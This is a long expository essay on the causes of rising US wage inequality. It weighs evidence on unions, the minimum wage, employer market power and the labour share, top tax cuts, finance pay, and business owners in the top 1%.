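There are good reasons to doubt that local economic decline explains the link between union coverage and non-union pay. The regressions allow for separate trends in each state and each industry, so the estimate depends on whether coverage fell faster in, say, Michigan manufacturing than the trends for Michigan and for manufacturing would predict. Statewide coverage has no clear positive effect on non-union pay once the regressions include coverage in the worker's own industry, although a general local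 slump should make one appear. Higher coverage also raises non-union pay most in the lower middle of the wage distribution and reduces it above roughly the 80th percentile, much as unions do for their own members, whereas competition from Chinese imports lowered men's wages fairly evenly.

The evidence is weakest for recent years. When Fortin and colleagues also control for coverage across a broader group of industries, the estimate for 2000 to 2017 falls to 0.07% with a standard error of 0.05, which is compatible with no effect. They had earlier tried a test that should have been cleaner, using the right-to-work laws that Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin passed between 2011 and 2015. These laws forbid contracts that make union dues a condition of employment. Non-union wages fell afterwards, but the estimates were too imprecise to determine what that implied for inequality.

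So the direct 20% is better supported than the 40%. Even the 20% may be somewhat high, because workers who get union jobs differ from those who do not in ways that surveys miss. DiNardo and colleagues thought their method, which Fortin and colleagues reuse for the direct effect, probably overstated the effect for this reason.

The best evidence that unions narrow pay differences comes from the middle of the 20th century, when changes in law and wartime policy helped unions grow. Farber, Herbst, Kuziemko and Naidu, whose results Fortin and colleagues summarise, used differences between states in the effects of the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected the right to organise, and of the National War Labor Board. They found that unionisation reduced wage dispersion. They calculate that the direct effect of union growth accounts for 46% of the fall in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles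 from 1936 to 1968, while the direct effect of union decline accounts for only 16% of its rise from 1968 to 2014. Including spillovers would raise both figures.

### How far up the minimum wage reaches

Researchers have debated the minimum wage's spillovers for longer than those of unions. *Wage Inequality in the United States During the 1980s* (Lee, 1999) uses the fact that a single federal minimum matters more in states where wages are low. Lee measured each state's "effective minimum", the minimum wage relative to the state's median wage, and compared it with the pay gap between the median and the 10th percentile.

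During the 1980s this gap grew by about 20 log points in the three lowest-wage states and hardly at all in the three highest-wage ones. A falling national minimum wage would produce that pattern, while a nationwide change in technology would not obviously do so. Lee concluded that the falling minimum accounted for almost all of the growth in the gap. If so, technology can explain very little of the rise in inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution.

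*The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to U.S. Wage Inequality* (Autor, Manning and Smith, 2016) identifies two faults in the method. One is that it measures both the minimum wage and the 10th percentile relative to the median, so a sampling error in the median distorts both measures. If a state has a minimum of $4, a 10th percentile of $5 and a median of $10, but the survey puts the median at $10.50, the minimum appears to fall from 40% of the median to 38%, and the 10th percentile from 50% to 48%. The data then show a weaker minimum and a wider gap between the 10th percentile and the median, though neither has changed.

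Their other objection is to Lee's assumption that high-wage and low-wage states would be equally unequal without a minimum wage. Autor, Manning and Smith tested it with the gap between the 60th and 40th percentiles, where wages are well above the level the minimum affects. High-wage states had wider gaps there too. They also have lower effective minimums, so Lee's method counts inequality that would have existed anyway as an effect of the lower minimum. Lee had already warned that the assumption might not hold for men.

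Autor, Manning and Smith therefore relied on changes in the minimum wage that legislators enacted, which survey errors in the median wage cannot cause, and allowed each state its own level and trend of inequality. This made the estimated effect much smaller. Among women, the pay gap between the median and the 10th percentile grew by nearly 25 log points from 1979 to 1989. The three economists estimate that it would still have grown by 11 to 15 points if the minimum had kept pace with inflation, so the fall in the real minimum explains 40% to 55% of the growth. It explains 30% to 40% for men and women together, and almost none for men alone.

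This method also has a weakness in the 1980s, the decade that matters most. Only one state besides Alaska adopted a minimum above the federal level between 1979 and 1985, which leaves almost no variation to learn from. Autor, Manning and Smith therefore had to estimate the effect from data running to 2012 and apply it to the 1980s. Fortin and colleagues, using one method throughout, find larger spillovers in the earlier period. Of the workers who would have earned less than the minimum without it, 37% ended up above it in 1979–1988, compared with 20% of men and 26% of women in 2000–2017. A large and lasting fall in the federal minimum may have a larger effect than the small, often temporary changes that states made later.

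The change over time probably explains part of the disagreement. When Autor, Manning and Smith applied Lee's method to their longer run of data, they still got large effects, so much of the difference comes from the method. The studies disagree most about men. Fortin and colleagues' estimates imply that the falling minimum wage alone would have widened men's lower pay gap by more than it actually widened in the 1980s. For women, all of these studies find a substantial effect.

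Misreported wages can also look like spillovers. If some people on a minimum of $7.25 tell an interviewer they earn $7.50, the data will show too many workers just above the minimum. Autor, Manning and Smith could not rule out that all the spillovers they measured came from such errors. Fortin and colleagues assumed, as a test, that half the wages reported below the minimum were mistakes by people who earned exactly the minimum, with matching mistakes above it. Under that assumption, the share of affected men pushed above the minimum falls from 37% to 27% in 1979–1988 and from 20% to 8% in 2000–2017. The correction thus removes most of the measured spillover among men only in the later period. It also moves many workers from below the minimum up to it, so the minimum's total effect on inequality shrinks by less than its spillovers do.

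More recently, *The Minimum Wage and Inequality Between Groups* (Blau, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that minimum wages substantially reduce gender, racial and ethnic pay gaps up to at least the 20th percentile, which is higher than the minimum usually reaches directly. The data come from the same government survey, though, so the doubt about misreporting applies here too.

### The job ladder and the college premium

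None of this addresses the college premium, where the technological explanation is strongest. Vogel (2023) argues in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage* that the minimum wage also affects the premium, but slowly, because workers have to change jobs before the effect spreads.

In Vogel's model, an unemployed person's first job pays the minimum wage. Each later offer from a new employer leads to a bargain somewhere between the current wage and what the worker's output is worth:

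new wage = (1 − β) × current wage + β × value of the worker's output

Here β is the worker's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. If β is 0.25 and output is worth $20 an hour, successive jobs pay $8, $11, $13.25 and $14.94 with a minimum wage of $8. With a minimum of $10, they pay $10, $12.50, $14.38 and $15.78. The higher minimum raises hourly pay by $2 in the first job and still raises it by 84 cents in the fourth.

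But someone already earning $11 gets nothing on the day the minimum rises. The gains come later, as workers who started at $10 move up in place of those who started at $8. This delay could explain why studies of year-to-year changes, including that of Autor, Manning and Smith, find small spillovers. The same process suggests why the college premium should respond to the minimum, because graduates are less likely to earn it and cutting it mainly lowers the pay of non-graduates.

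To measure the effect, Vogel added one term to Katz and Murphy's equation for the race between education and technology. With annual US data for 1963 to 2017, the main version is

ln(college wage ÷ non-college wage) = constant − 0.56 × ln(relative supply of graduates) − 0.20 × ln(real minimum wage) + 0.021 × years

Other versions, with a more flexible time trend or a different measure of the minimum, put the minimum-wage elasticity as low as 0.14. The real minimum fell by 27% between 1979 and 1989. Before rounding, the elasticities are 0.136 and 0.195, which gives

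27% × 0.136 = 3.7%, and 27% × 0.195 = 5.3%

The college premium rose by 13.4% over the decade, and the falling minimum wage explains roughly a third of that rise. The supply of graduates grew more slowly than in the 1970s, which added another 6.2% to 7.2%, or about half of the rise.

Each of these figures comes from changing one factor and leaving the rest of history as it was, so they can't be added up to leave technology with the remaining sixth. In the same equation, growing demand for graduates raises the premium by about 2.1% a year, or about 21% over the decade, which is more than the whole increase. Without that growth in demand, the rising number of graduates would have pushed the premium down.

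Including the minimum wage in the equation may also help explain why demand for graduates seemed to slow just as computers spread. Without it, estimated demand growth is 2.4% a year in data for 1963 to 1987 and 1.8% in data for the full period. With it, the estimates are 2.2% and 2.1%. On this reading, demand kept growing at much the same pace, and the premium rose more slowly after the 1980s partly because the minimum wage stopped falling.

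The one-third figure warrants caution. It comes from 55 annual observations, in which the minimum wage, the supply of graduates and the time trend all move slowly. An earlier study by Autor, Katz and Kearney found no clear effect of the minimum wage with a cubic time trend. Using their data, Vogel gets the same result with a cubic trend but finds an effect with every other trend tried, up to the sixth degree.

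The figure also fits poorly with the finding of DiNardo and colleagues that the minimum wage explained none of the rise in the premium for men with 20 to 29 years' experience, and only 10% for men in their first decade of work. Part of the conflict arises because they compared graduates with people who had finished high school, whereas Vogel's comparison group also includes dropouts, who gain most from a minimum wage. They also assumed there were no spillovers, which make up most of Vogel's long-run effect.

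Evidence from individual states makes the mechanism more believable. Vogel finds that in the first year after a state changes its minimum wage, the premium moves by about as much as the direct effect alone would predict. Over longer periods, the response is about three times as large, and the effect on wages gradually spreads to workers higher in the wage distribution.

The working paper gave the minimum wage "a central role" in shaping the college premium, but the abstract of the published version, Vogel (2025), gives it only "a role" and attaches no share to it. The published abstract puts more weight on the 1980s fall in less educated workers' real wages, which the minimum wage helps to explain, and on a response that grows substantially over three years. One third is therefore best read as an early estimate of the effect's possible size. The more limited claim still matters because the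 race model does not easily explain falling pay. Task displacement, a lower wage floor, or both could explain it.

### Lost jobs, and why unions shrank

DiNardo and colleagues, Fortin and colleagues, and Vogel all assume that a higher minimum wage would not have cost jobs. This assumption lowers their estimates of the minimum wage's effect on wage inequality. If a worker earning $5 an hour loses their job, that wage disappears from the data and the remaining wages look more equal. When DiNardo and colleagues allowed for moderate job losses, the share of the increase in the spread of men's pay that they attributed to the minimum wage rose from 25% to 29%.

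A higher minimum wage would not help workers who lost their jobs because of it, but most estimates of those losses are small. According to Autor, Manning and Smith, the Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2014 that raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $9 would reduce employment by less than 0.1%. But undoing a 27% fall in the minimum would take a 37% rise, which is larger than that proposal, and the effects of a modest increase may not predict those of a big one. Economists still disagree about how high the minimum can go before it causes serious job losses. *The 30-Year Debate Over the Minimum Wage Is Still Not Settled* (Jayakumar, 2026) collects recent articles, including one from November 2025 on economists' growing doubts about high minimums. If the losses were large, a higher minimum could narrow the gaps in hourly pay while widening those in annual income.

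The minimum wage lost value because Congress left it at $3.35 for most of the 1980s, but technology may well have contributed to the decline of unions. Autor, Manning and Smith list falling union membership among the main causes of rising inequality, and add that the sharp contraction of manufacturing employment early in the 1980s contributed to that fall. If machines or imports eliminated jobs in the factories where unions were strong, they caused part of the rise in inequality attributed to the decline of unions.

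The reweighting method deals with some of this. DiNardo and colleagues restore 1979 union coverage among workers with the same traits, including their industry, so they count the move of jobs from factories to shops and offices as a change in workers' characteristics, not as union decline. Fortin and colleagues calculate the direct effect in the same way. The method still counts the decline within industries, which could reflect employers' resistance, changes in labour law or its enforcement, or the closure of union plants in particular. If a union car plant installed robots and laid off half its members, non-union plants would employ a larger share of the industry's workers. The method would attribute the resulting change in pay to union decline, although the robots caused that decline. The attribution would be correct if the plant had instead moved to a state with weaker labour law to escape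 the union.

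## Market concentration and employers' power over wages

Unions and the minimum wage mainly affect how pay differs between workers. Market power can also lower the labour share by moving income from workers as a group to the owners of firms. American workers' share of nonfarm business income peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It was still 63.9% in early 2000, according to a 2017 release cited in *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Later revisions may have changed the figure for 2000 a little, but most of the fall clearly came after that year.

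The Commerce Department's measure, which divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income, is lower than the Bureau's. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two measures differ partly because the Bureau leaves out government and housing, and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour.

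### From the markup to the labour share

Suppose a firm pays $20 an hour, and one more hour of work produces 10 more units. Each extra unit then costs $2. If the firm sells it for $2.20, the markup is 1.10.

The other number needed is labour's output elasticity, the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1% more labour. Take it to be 0.70. The last hour of work then produces 70% as much as the average hour, so the average hour produces about 14.3 units and brings in $31.43. The worker gets $20 of that, or 64%. In general, if the firm can hire freely at the going wage,

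labour share = labour's output elasticity ÷ markup

If the firm raises its price to $2.50, the markup becomes 1.25 and the labour share falls to 0.70 ÷ 1.25, or 56%. The wage stays at $20, but it buys less if other firms raise their prices too. The formula gives labour's share of sales, which equals its share of income only when the firm buys no materials.

Monopsony, an employer's power to pay less than workers contribute because they have few good alternatives, adds a second gap. Suppose the firm employs 100 people at $20 and has to offer $20.05 to attract one more. It must then pay everybody the extra five cents, so the new worker really costs $20.05 plus $5, or $25.05 an hour. The firm hires only if the worker brings in at least that much. Pay therefore settles at about 80% of what the last worker adds to revenue. Economists call the ratio of that contribution to the wage the markdown,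 here about 1.25, and the formula becomes

labour share = labour's output elasticity ÷ (markup × markdown)

With a markup of 1.10, the labour share is now only 51%. This can happen even if the firm is not the only employer in town, because workers may not know about other jobs or may be unable to commute to them. Van Reenen (2024), in a comment on Deb and colleagues' *Market Power and Wage Inequality*, notes that studies generally find employers have a nontrivial amount of market power. But that power would have to have grown to explain a falling labour share.

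The drop from 64% to 56% in the first example could come from a higher markup, a markdown that rises from 1 to 1.14, or automation that lowers labour's elasticity from 0.70 to 0.62. Economists therefore have to measure markups separately.

### Have markups risen?

Outsiders cannot observe a firm's marginal cost, so De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, turn the formula round:

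markup = output elasticity of an input × sales ÷ spending on that input

The input is "cost of goods sold", a line in company accounts that combines materials, energy and the labour that goes directly into production. The main data cover US listed firms from 1955 to 2016. These firms employed 29% of private-sector workers in 2000.

"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" finds that the average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median markup stayed flat, while the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. Overheads grew from 15% to 21% of total costs, which would justify somewhat higher prices, but average profits after all costs still rose from about 1% of sales to 8%.

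With an elasticity of 0.70, those two markups would imply labour shares of 58% and 43%. That is a drop of more than 14 percentage points in 36 years, larger than the whole fall in the official series since 1960.

Much of the mismatch comes from how markups are averaged. Take two firms with sales of $100 each, one with a markup of 1.10 and the other with 2.50. They spend about $64 and $28 on labour, so their combined labour share is 46%. Their sales-weighted average markup is 1.80, which would imply a labour share of 39%. Weighting the firms by their costs gives an average of 1.53, which implies the correct 46%. High-markup firms account for a smaller share of labour spending than of sales, so a sales-weighted average exaggerates their effect on the labour share. De Loecker and colleagues find a smaller rise in markups with cost weights, but they prefer sales weights in order to capture the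 movement of sales towards high-markup firms.

A more damaging criticism is that the original computer code dropped 27% of the available observations for reasons the article did not mention. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found this when they reran the code for a comment with the same title. The code left out a firm in any year when its accounts lacked a figure for either capital or overheads. Ford, Delta and UPS, for example, have not consistently reported overheads. Firms that do not report them tend to have lower markups, and the gap has grown over time, so leaving them out made the rise in markups look steeper.

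With those observations restored, the average markup rises more gradually until 2008 and then jumps, almost entirely because of finance and insurance. The jump is largely an accounting quirk, because the database counts the interest that financial firms receive as sales but usually doesn't count the interest they pay as a cost. With this method, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rises from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance, the average markup rises only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. At an elasticity of 0.70, that increase would lower the labour share by about two points. When Benkard and colleagues weight firms by cost, they find little or no change in the average markup.

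De Loecker and his co-authors replied in 2025 that these results came from outliers in the pharmaceutical industry, small firms that reported costs but hardly any sales. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole industry and got nearly the same answer. They object that the reply removed firms with unusually low markups but kept those with unusually high ones. Even when only the disputed firms are removed, the rise is half as large as the original, according to a Japanese economics blog's account of the exchange (himaginary, 2025, *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*).

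Other economists think the case for rising market power does not depend on this one dataset. Baker and Scott Morton argue that several studies with very different methods, each with its own weaknesses, reach the same conclusion. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, add that profit rates and stock-market values have risen along with markups. Those trends are real, but profits also rise when firms pay workers less, and share prices also rise when interest rates fall.

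The timing of the rise in markups also fits poorly with the fall in the labour share. De Loecker and colleagues describe markups as rising sharply from 1980 to 2000, stagnating in the 2000s and rising again from about 2010, but the labour share fell most in the 2000s. The present evidence supports at most a modest rise in the average markup, with large increases at a few firms, and this probably accounts for a small part of the fall in the labour share.

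### Superstar firms or weak antitrust

In both versions of the data, sales have moved towards firms with high markups. This shift can lower the overall labour share even if no firm's own labour share changes. Suppose high-markup firms spend 40% of their income on labour and other firms spend 70%. If the high-markup firms' share of the market grows from 20% to 50%, the overall labour share falls from 64% to 55%.

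David Autor and his co-authors attribute the shift to "superstar firms". They argue that new technology and easier comparison between sellers let the most productive firms win more customers. For example, a retailer with excellent logistics software can use it in a thousand shops for little more than it costs to use in ten. Thomas Philippon blames policy instead in *The Great Reversal* (2019). He argues that regulators became less willing to block mergers and barriers to entry grew, so large firms faced less competition.

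Both accounts predict greater concentration and a lower labour share, so neither of those facts can decide between them. Other evidence could:

| Evidence | If technology favours the best firms | If antitrust weakened and entry became harder |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Leaders offer lower prices or better products | Leaders charge more for much the same products |
| Investment | Leaders invest heavily, especially in software and research | Leaders invest less because rivals threaten them less |
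| Entry | New firms keep trying, but few catch up | Few firms enter even where profits are high |
| Europe | Similar trends, since firms there can buy similar technology | Weaker trends wherever enforcement stayed stricter |

Evidence on investment supports Philippon's account. He and Germán Gutiérrez found that concentration rose mainly because domestic competition declined, and that leading firms then invested less, particularly in intangible assets such as software and patents. De Loecker and colleagues summarise this work and consider their own results consistent with it. They also warn that measures of concentration depend heavily on how researchers define a market. If the same three national chains replace the local monopolist in every town, national concentration rises even though shoppers in each town have more choice.

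The evidence on pricing points more towards technology. If weaker enforcement had freed established firms from competition, they should have raised their own markups. De Loecker and colleagues attribute about a third of the increase in the average markup to such rises. In the fuller sample without finance, Benkard and colleagues find that markups within firms fell, and that the average rose only because sales shifted to high-markup firms. Weak antitrust policy could still have contributed, because a dominant firm that buys its competitors also gains their sales, and the calculation would count this as a shift between firms.

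The entry of new firms has slowed, as Philippon's account predicts, although a superstar firm's lead might also discourage newcomers. Evidence from Europe is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on American policy. De Loecker and Goldberg report in *The state of competition* that trends first documented in the United States have since appeared across Europe and other rich countries. But they appeared later there, so American policy could still explain why they appeared first in the United States.

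Studies of single industries avoid some of these problems because researchers can look at actual products and costs. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviews the studies that cover long periods and concludes that technology mattered a great deal, while the studies do not point to weak antitrust enforcement as a cause of greater market power. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024) are similarly sceptical. These sceptics are not entirely independent of one another, since Miller and Yurukoglu wrote the comment on the markup data with Benkard.

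The two accounts can also both be right. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, fitted a model to US data for 1980 to 2016 and needed changes in both technology and market structure to reproduce the data. But those data included estimated markups, so doubts about the estimates also apply to the model. Mordecai Kurz, in a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, argues that innovation gives a firm a temporary monopoly, and that permissive policy since 1981 has let firms prolong their monopolies by buying competitors and accumulating patents. Whether lobbying made the policy permissive is a separate question.

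On balance, the evidence favours technology as the reason large firms grew. The investment evidence gives some reason to think weak competition then helped them keep their position, but nobody has measured how much of the fall in the labour share this explains.

### Did workers lose power instead?

*The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) offers a different explanation for high profits and a low labour share. Firms may have had market power all along, but workers used to get part of the resulting profits.

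Suppose a firm earns $100 million. It needs to pay $56 million to attract its workers and $24 million for its buildings and machines, which leaves $20 million. A strong union wins half of that for the workers, who then receive $66 million. The extra $10 million is worker rent, the part of pay above what people could earn in their next best job. If the union disappears, the labour share falls from 66% to 56%, though the firm has as many rivals as before and charges the same prices.

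Such a firm's accounts would look much like those of a firm that had gained a monopoly. Its labour costs fall while its sales do not, so De Loecker and colleagues' method would probably show a higher markup. Monopsony causes a similar problem, because the method assumes that firms cannot influence the prices of their inputs, including wages.

Stansbury and Summers therefore use unemployment and inflation to choose between the explanations. A firm that gains monopoly power raises its price, sells less and needs fewer workers. If this had happened across the economy, unemployment should have risen. Instead, average unemployment and inflation fell substantially after the early 1980s, according to a Brookings summary. A loss of bargaining power among workers would explain both declines, because when people have little power to demand raises, unemployment can fall further before wages and prices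 start rising faster.

Stansbury and Summers also compared individual workers, industries and states. Where measures of worker power had declined, they found lower wages, higher profit shares and a larger fall in the unemployment rate at which inflation stays stable. These are associations, and other causes are possible. For example, a surge of imports could both weaken a union and lower its members' pay. But a rival explanation has to account for higher profits as well as lower wages, and import competition would normally reduce the profits of the firms it affects.

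The timing is also a problem for this explanation, because unions had already lost much of their strength in the 1980s, but the labour share fell mostly after 2000. The explanation fits better if workers later lost power in other ways.

In *Rebuilding Worker Power*, Mishel (2020) lists several ways employers may have held down wages. Between 28% and 46% of private-sector workers have signed agreements that forbid them to join a competitor. Companies have moved jobs such as cleaning to subcontractors that pay less. In a calculation Mishel calls speculative, average wages would fall by 2.25% if 15% of all employment moved in this way and pay in those jobs fell by 15%. Large buyers have also put pressure on their suppliers. The share of suppliers' revenue from dominant buyers rose from 5% in 1979 to 19% in 2014, and Nathan Wilmers estimates that this lowered annual earnings by 3.4 percentage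 points.

Mishel concludes that monopoly and concentration among employers have not significantly held down wages. Employer concentration mainly affects rural areas and does not seem to have grown in four decades, which is a good reason to doubt that it explains the trend in wages. But a dominant buyer that forces down its suppliers' prices is also using market power, and Mishel counts this separately, as a change in corporate structure. The disagreement about monopoly is therefore partly about which practices the term covers.

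### Competition for workers after 2020

If employers have power over wages because workers have few alternatives, pay should rise when workers gain more alternatives, even if nobody becomes more productive. In the monopsony example, the firm had to raise its wage by five cents to attract one more worker, and it paid each worker about 80% of the value that the last one hired added. If workers became more willing to change jobs, so that a three-cent raise was enough, they would receive about 87%.

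Employers were short of staff during the recovery from the pandemic, and from 2019 to 2024 hourly pay grew much faster near the bottom than at the median. Neither automation nor the supply of graduates obviously explains why this gap, which opened in the 1980s, narrowed so quickly.

Monopsony is only one possible reason. Restaurants have to pay more if fewer people want to work in them, even in a perfectly competitive market. Some states also raised their minimum wages. Job changes could help distinguish these causes. If employers lost power, workers should have left low-paying firms for better-paying ones at a faster rate, and those who moved should have received the largest raises. A higher minimum wage would also have raised pay for workers who stayed.

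Wage growth for low-paid workers stalled in 2025, and they stopped catching up with the middle. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that real wage growth across the workforce turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since 2022, but a national average cannot show whether low-paid workers have since lost ground to the middle.

As employers competed for staff after 2020, pay gaps among workers narrowed, but the labour share fell to its lowest recorded level. It had risen during the recovery of the 2010s, which Mishel took as evidence that low unemployment restores workers' power. Competition for low-paid workers can evidently make wages more equal without stopping a shift of income from wages to profits.

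Rising prices account for most of the latest fall in workers' share of income. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose 3.5% and output per hour rose 2.1%, so labour costs per unit of output rose only 1.4%. Output prices rose 4.7%. Workers' share therefore fell by about 3%, or somewhat under two percentage points, while nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 17.8%. A rising markup would produce this pattern, but a single year is too short to distinguish a lasting change from wages that are slow to catch up with inflation. Wages had still not caught up by the third quarter, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) index of the labour share fell by another 0.7%, which implies a share of about 52.5%.

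## Taxes, finance and pay at the very top

Market power moves income from workers to owners, so it explains little about the pay of the many people at the very top who are employees, such as chief executives and bankers. Education and automation explain little of it either, since a schoolteacher and a hedge-fund manager may both hold postgraduate degrees and do hardly any routine work. Wages at the very top grew fastest in the two decades before 2000, when Congress cut top tax rates, governments loosened the rules on banks and large companies grew larger.

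### Three responses to a lower tax rate

The top federal income tax rate in the United States fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, so a person in the top bracket went from keeping 30 cents of an extra dollar to keeping 72 cents. In 2014 the economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva distinguished three ways high earners might respond.

When top tax rates fall, high earners might work more. A consultant who takes on another client earns more by producing more, and nobody else's income has to fall. High earners might also put less effort into avoiding tax. The owner of a firm has good reason to leave profits in it when the top rate is 70%, but may as well take them as salary when the rate is 28%. The income on the owner's tax return then rises, although the money was already theirs.

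Executives might also respond by bargaining harder. An executive who wins another $1 million from the board keeps $300,000 after tax at the old rate and $720,000 at the new one. Unlike the other responses, this one raises top incomes by lowering other people's, because any money the executive wins without producing more has to come from shareholders or other employees.

Economists measure such responses as elasticities. Here the elasticity is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share that people keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. The three responses add up:

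total elasticity = work + avoidance + bargaining

If the total elasticity is 0.5, for example, raising the amount kept from each extra dollar from 30 to 72 cents, a factor of 2.4, raises reported top incomes by about 55%, because the square root of 2.4 is about 1.55. Tax returns would show the same rise whether it came from extra work, less avoidance or harder bargaining. But extra work should also raise national output, while less avoidance should not affect a measure of income that already includes untaxed income. Harder bargaining should raise top incomes on any measure without changing output.

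Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva found that cuts in top tax rates were associated with a larger share of pre-tax income for the top 1%, but not with faster economic growth. They also found that chief executives earned less in countries with higher top tax rates, even after controlling for the characteristics and performance of their firms. In the United States, chief executives' pay depended more on luck when top tax rates were low. For example, a rise in the world price of oil increases an oil company's profits, and its chief executive may get a bonus for that without having worked harder.

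The evidence on luck is the most direct support for the bargaining explanation, because one executive's extra effort cannot move the oil price. It isn't conclusive, because boards also increasingly paid executives in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises for any reason.

### Thirty major tax cuts

Comparisons of tax rates and top incomes have another weakness. If the rich win tax cuts because their incomes are already growing, the cuts are partly a result of inequality. David Hope and Julian Limberg tried to address this in a study that first appeared as an LSE working paper in 2020. They combined seven indicators of taxes on high incomes, capital and assets into one index for 18 rich countries from 1965 to 2015. They counted a fall in the index of at least two standard deviations in a year as a major tax cut. They found 30, including two under Ronald Reagan, in 1982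 and 1986–87, and none in France or Switzerland.

Hope and Limberg then matched each country that cut taxes with countries that did not do so that year but had a similar history of tax cuts over the previous five years. The matches also had similar trade, public spending, government debt and support for left-wing parties. The estimated effect is

change in the top 1% share after the tax cut − average change in the matched countries

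If the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income rises from 10% to 11.2% in a country that cuts taxes and from 10% to 10.5% in its matches, the effect is 0.7 percentage points. On average, the study found that a major tax cut raised the share by 0.6 points after three years and by a little over 0.7 after five. Top shares had moved in parallel in both groups before the cuts, which makes it less likely that growing top incomes brought the cuts about. This does not settle whether organised money did.

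The tax cuts had no clear effect on GDP per person or unemployment. Hope and Limberg take this as a sign that the rich bargained harder instead of working or investing more. This inference is weaker than it seems, because the extra work needed to explain the rise in the top 1%'s income share would barely show up in GDP. Suppose the top 1% receive $10 of every $100 of national income, and their share rises to 10.7% purely because they produce more. National income then only has to grow to about $100.80, and an extra 0.8% over five years is easy to miss among the booms and recessions of 18 countries. The lack of a clear effect is much better evidence against the claim that tax cuts for the rich make the whole economy grow substantially faster.

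The effect is also modest. Two tax cuts with the average effect would have raised the American top 1% share by about 1.5 percentage points. However, the effect was still growing after five years, and cuts as deep as the American ones may have had a larger effect than average.

### Bankers' pay and bank rules

Finance workers' pay advantage over other workers disappeared and then returned. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compared the industry with the rest of the private sector from 1909 to 2006. Until 1933, people in finance earned over 50% more than other workers on average. The advantage then shrank, mostly before 1950, and had almost disappeared by 1980. By 2000 it was back almost exactly at its 1930 level.

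Philippon and Reshef built an index of financial regulation from four kinds of rule: limits on where banks could open branches, the separation of commercial from investment banking, caps on interest rates, and the separation of banks from insurers. Governments introduced the most important of these rules in the 1930s and dismantled them between about 1980 and 1999. Educated workers left finance after the rules arrived and returned as governments removed them. Philippon and Reshef suggest this happened because tight rules gave highly skilled people little scope to design and trade complicated products.

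Education explains pay in finance well until 1990, but by 2006 people in finance earned 50% more than similarly educated people elsewhere, and chief executives in finance earned 250% more than other chief executives. Part of the premium compensates workers for risk. Finance salaries had become less predictable and rose more steeply over a career, and these changes can explain about half of the increase in the average premium. Some of the remainder may be worker rent. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2009), the working-paper version, estimated that rents made up 30% to 50% of the pay gap between finance and the rest of the private sector.

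Philippon and Reshef estimated finance's contribution to wage inequality by recalculating the wage distribution as if finance had kept its 1970 share of jobs and its wages had grown only as fast as the median wage elsewhere. Between 1970 and 2005, the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th rose from 3.5 to 5.15, and finance accounts for 6% of the increase. The ratio of the 97th percentile to the 10th rose from 5 to 9, and finance accounts for 15% of that increase. Finance's contribution reaches 26% on a measure that gives more weight to very high pay, but it drops to 15% when earnings above the survey's cap are estimated in a more conventional way.

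Philippon and Reshef find that technology contributed to high pay in finance, but less than deregulation did. Finance was an early buyer of computers, but they cannot fully explain the high pay, because the industry looked very similar in the 1920s. The size of financial markets cannot fully explain it either, because markets grew a great deal between 1945 and 1980 while the industry hired more people on ordinary pay.

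But the 1920s also had new office technology, such as telephones and tabulating machines, and Philippon and Reshef have no investment figures from before 1947 to test its effect. In both periods of high pay, many young technology companies were also selling shares to the public for the first time, and valuing them takes skill. Two turning points in one industry are not enough to separate the effects of new technology and these share sales from those of deregulation. But the link with deregulation also holds within individual branches of finance, which makes coincidence less likely.

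### Larger firms and scarce talent

Competition for talent could also raise top pay with no change in taxes or regulation. Suppose the best available manager would make a company worth 1% more than the next best. That difference is worth $10 million at a $1 billion company and $100 million at a $10 billion company, although the manager is no better. As companies grow, they should therefore bid more for the same small advantage in ability. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier built a model of executive pay on this idea in 2008. The same reasoning applies to a lawyer with larger clients or a singer who can sell recordings worldwide.

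When Philippon and Reshef applied the model to finance, differences in firm size explained only about 50 points of the 250% premium for chief executives. The finding that chief executives earn less in high-tax countries, even at comparable firms, also suggests that firm size doesn't fully explain their pay. But both tests compare executives with one another, so they can't detect an increase that growing firms brought to every chief executive's pay. Firm growth could therefore still be a major reason why executive pay rose in general.

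The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A larger company gives its chief executive more to bargain over, and a lower tax rate lets the executive keep more of what they win.

### The car dealers and doctors of the top 1%

Most people in the top 1% do not run listed companies. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) used tax records to link 11 million American firms to their owners. The firms are "pass-through" businesses, which pay no corporate income tax; their profits are taxed as the owners' income instead. In 2014 more than 69% of the top 1% and more than 84% of the top 0.1% had some income of this kind. In the top 0.1%, the typical firm is a regional business with about 100 employees and $20 million in sales, such as a car dealer or drinks distributor. For the rest of the top 1%, it is a single office of consultants, lawyers, doctors or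 dentists.

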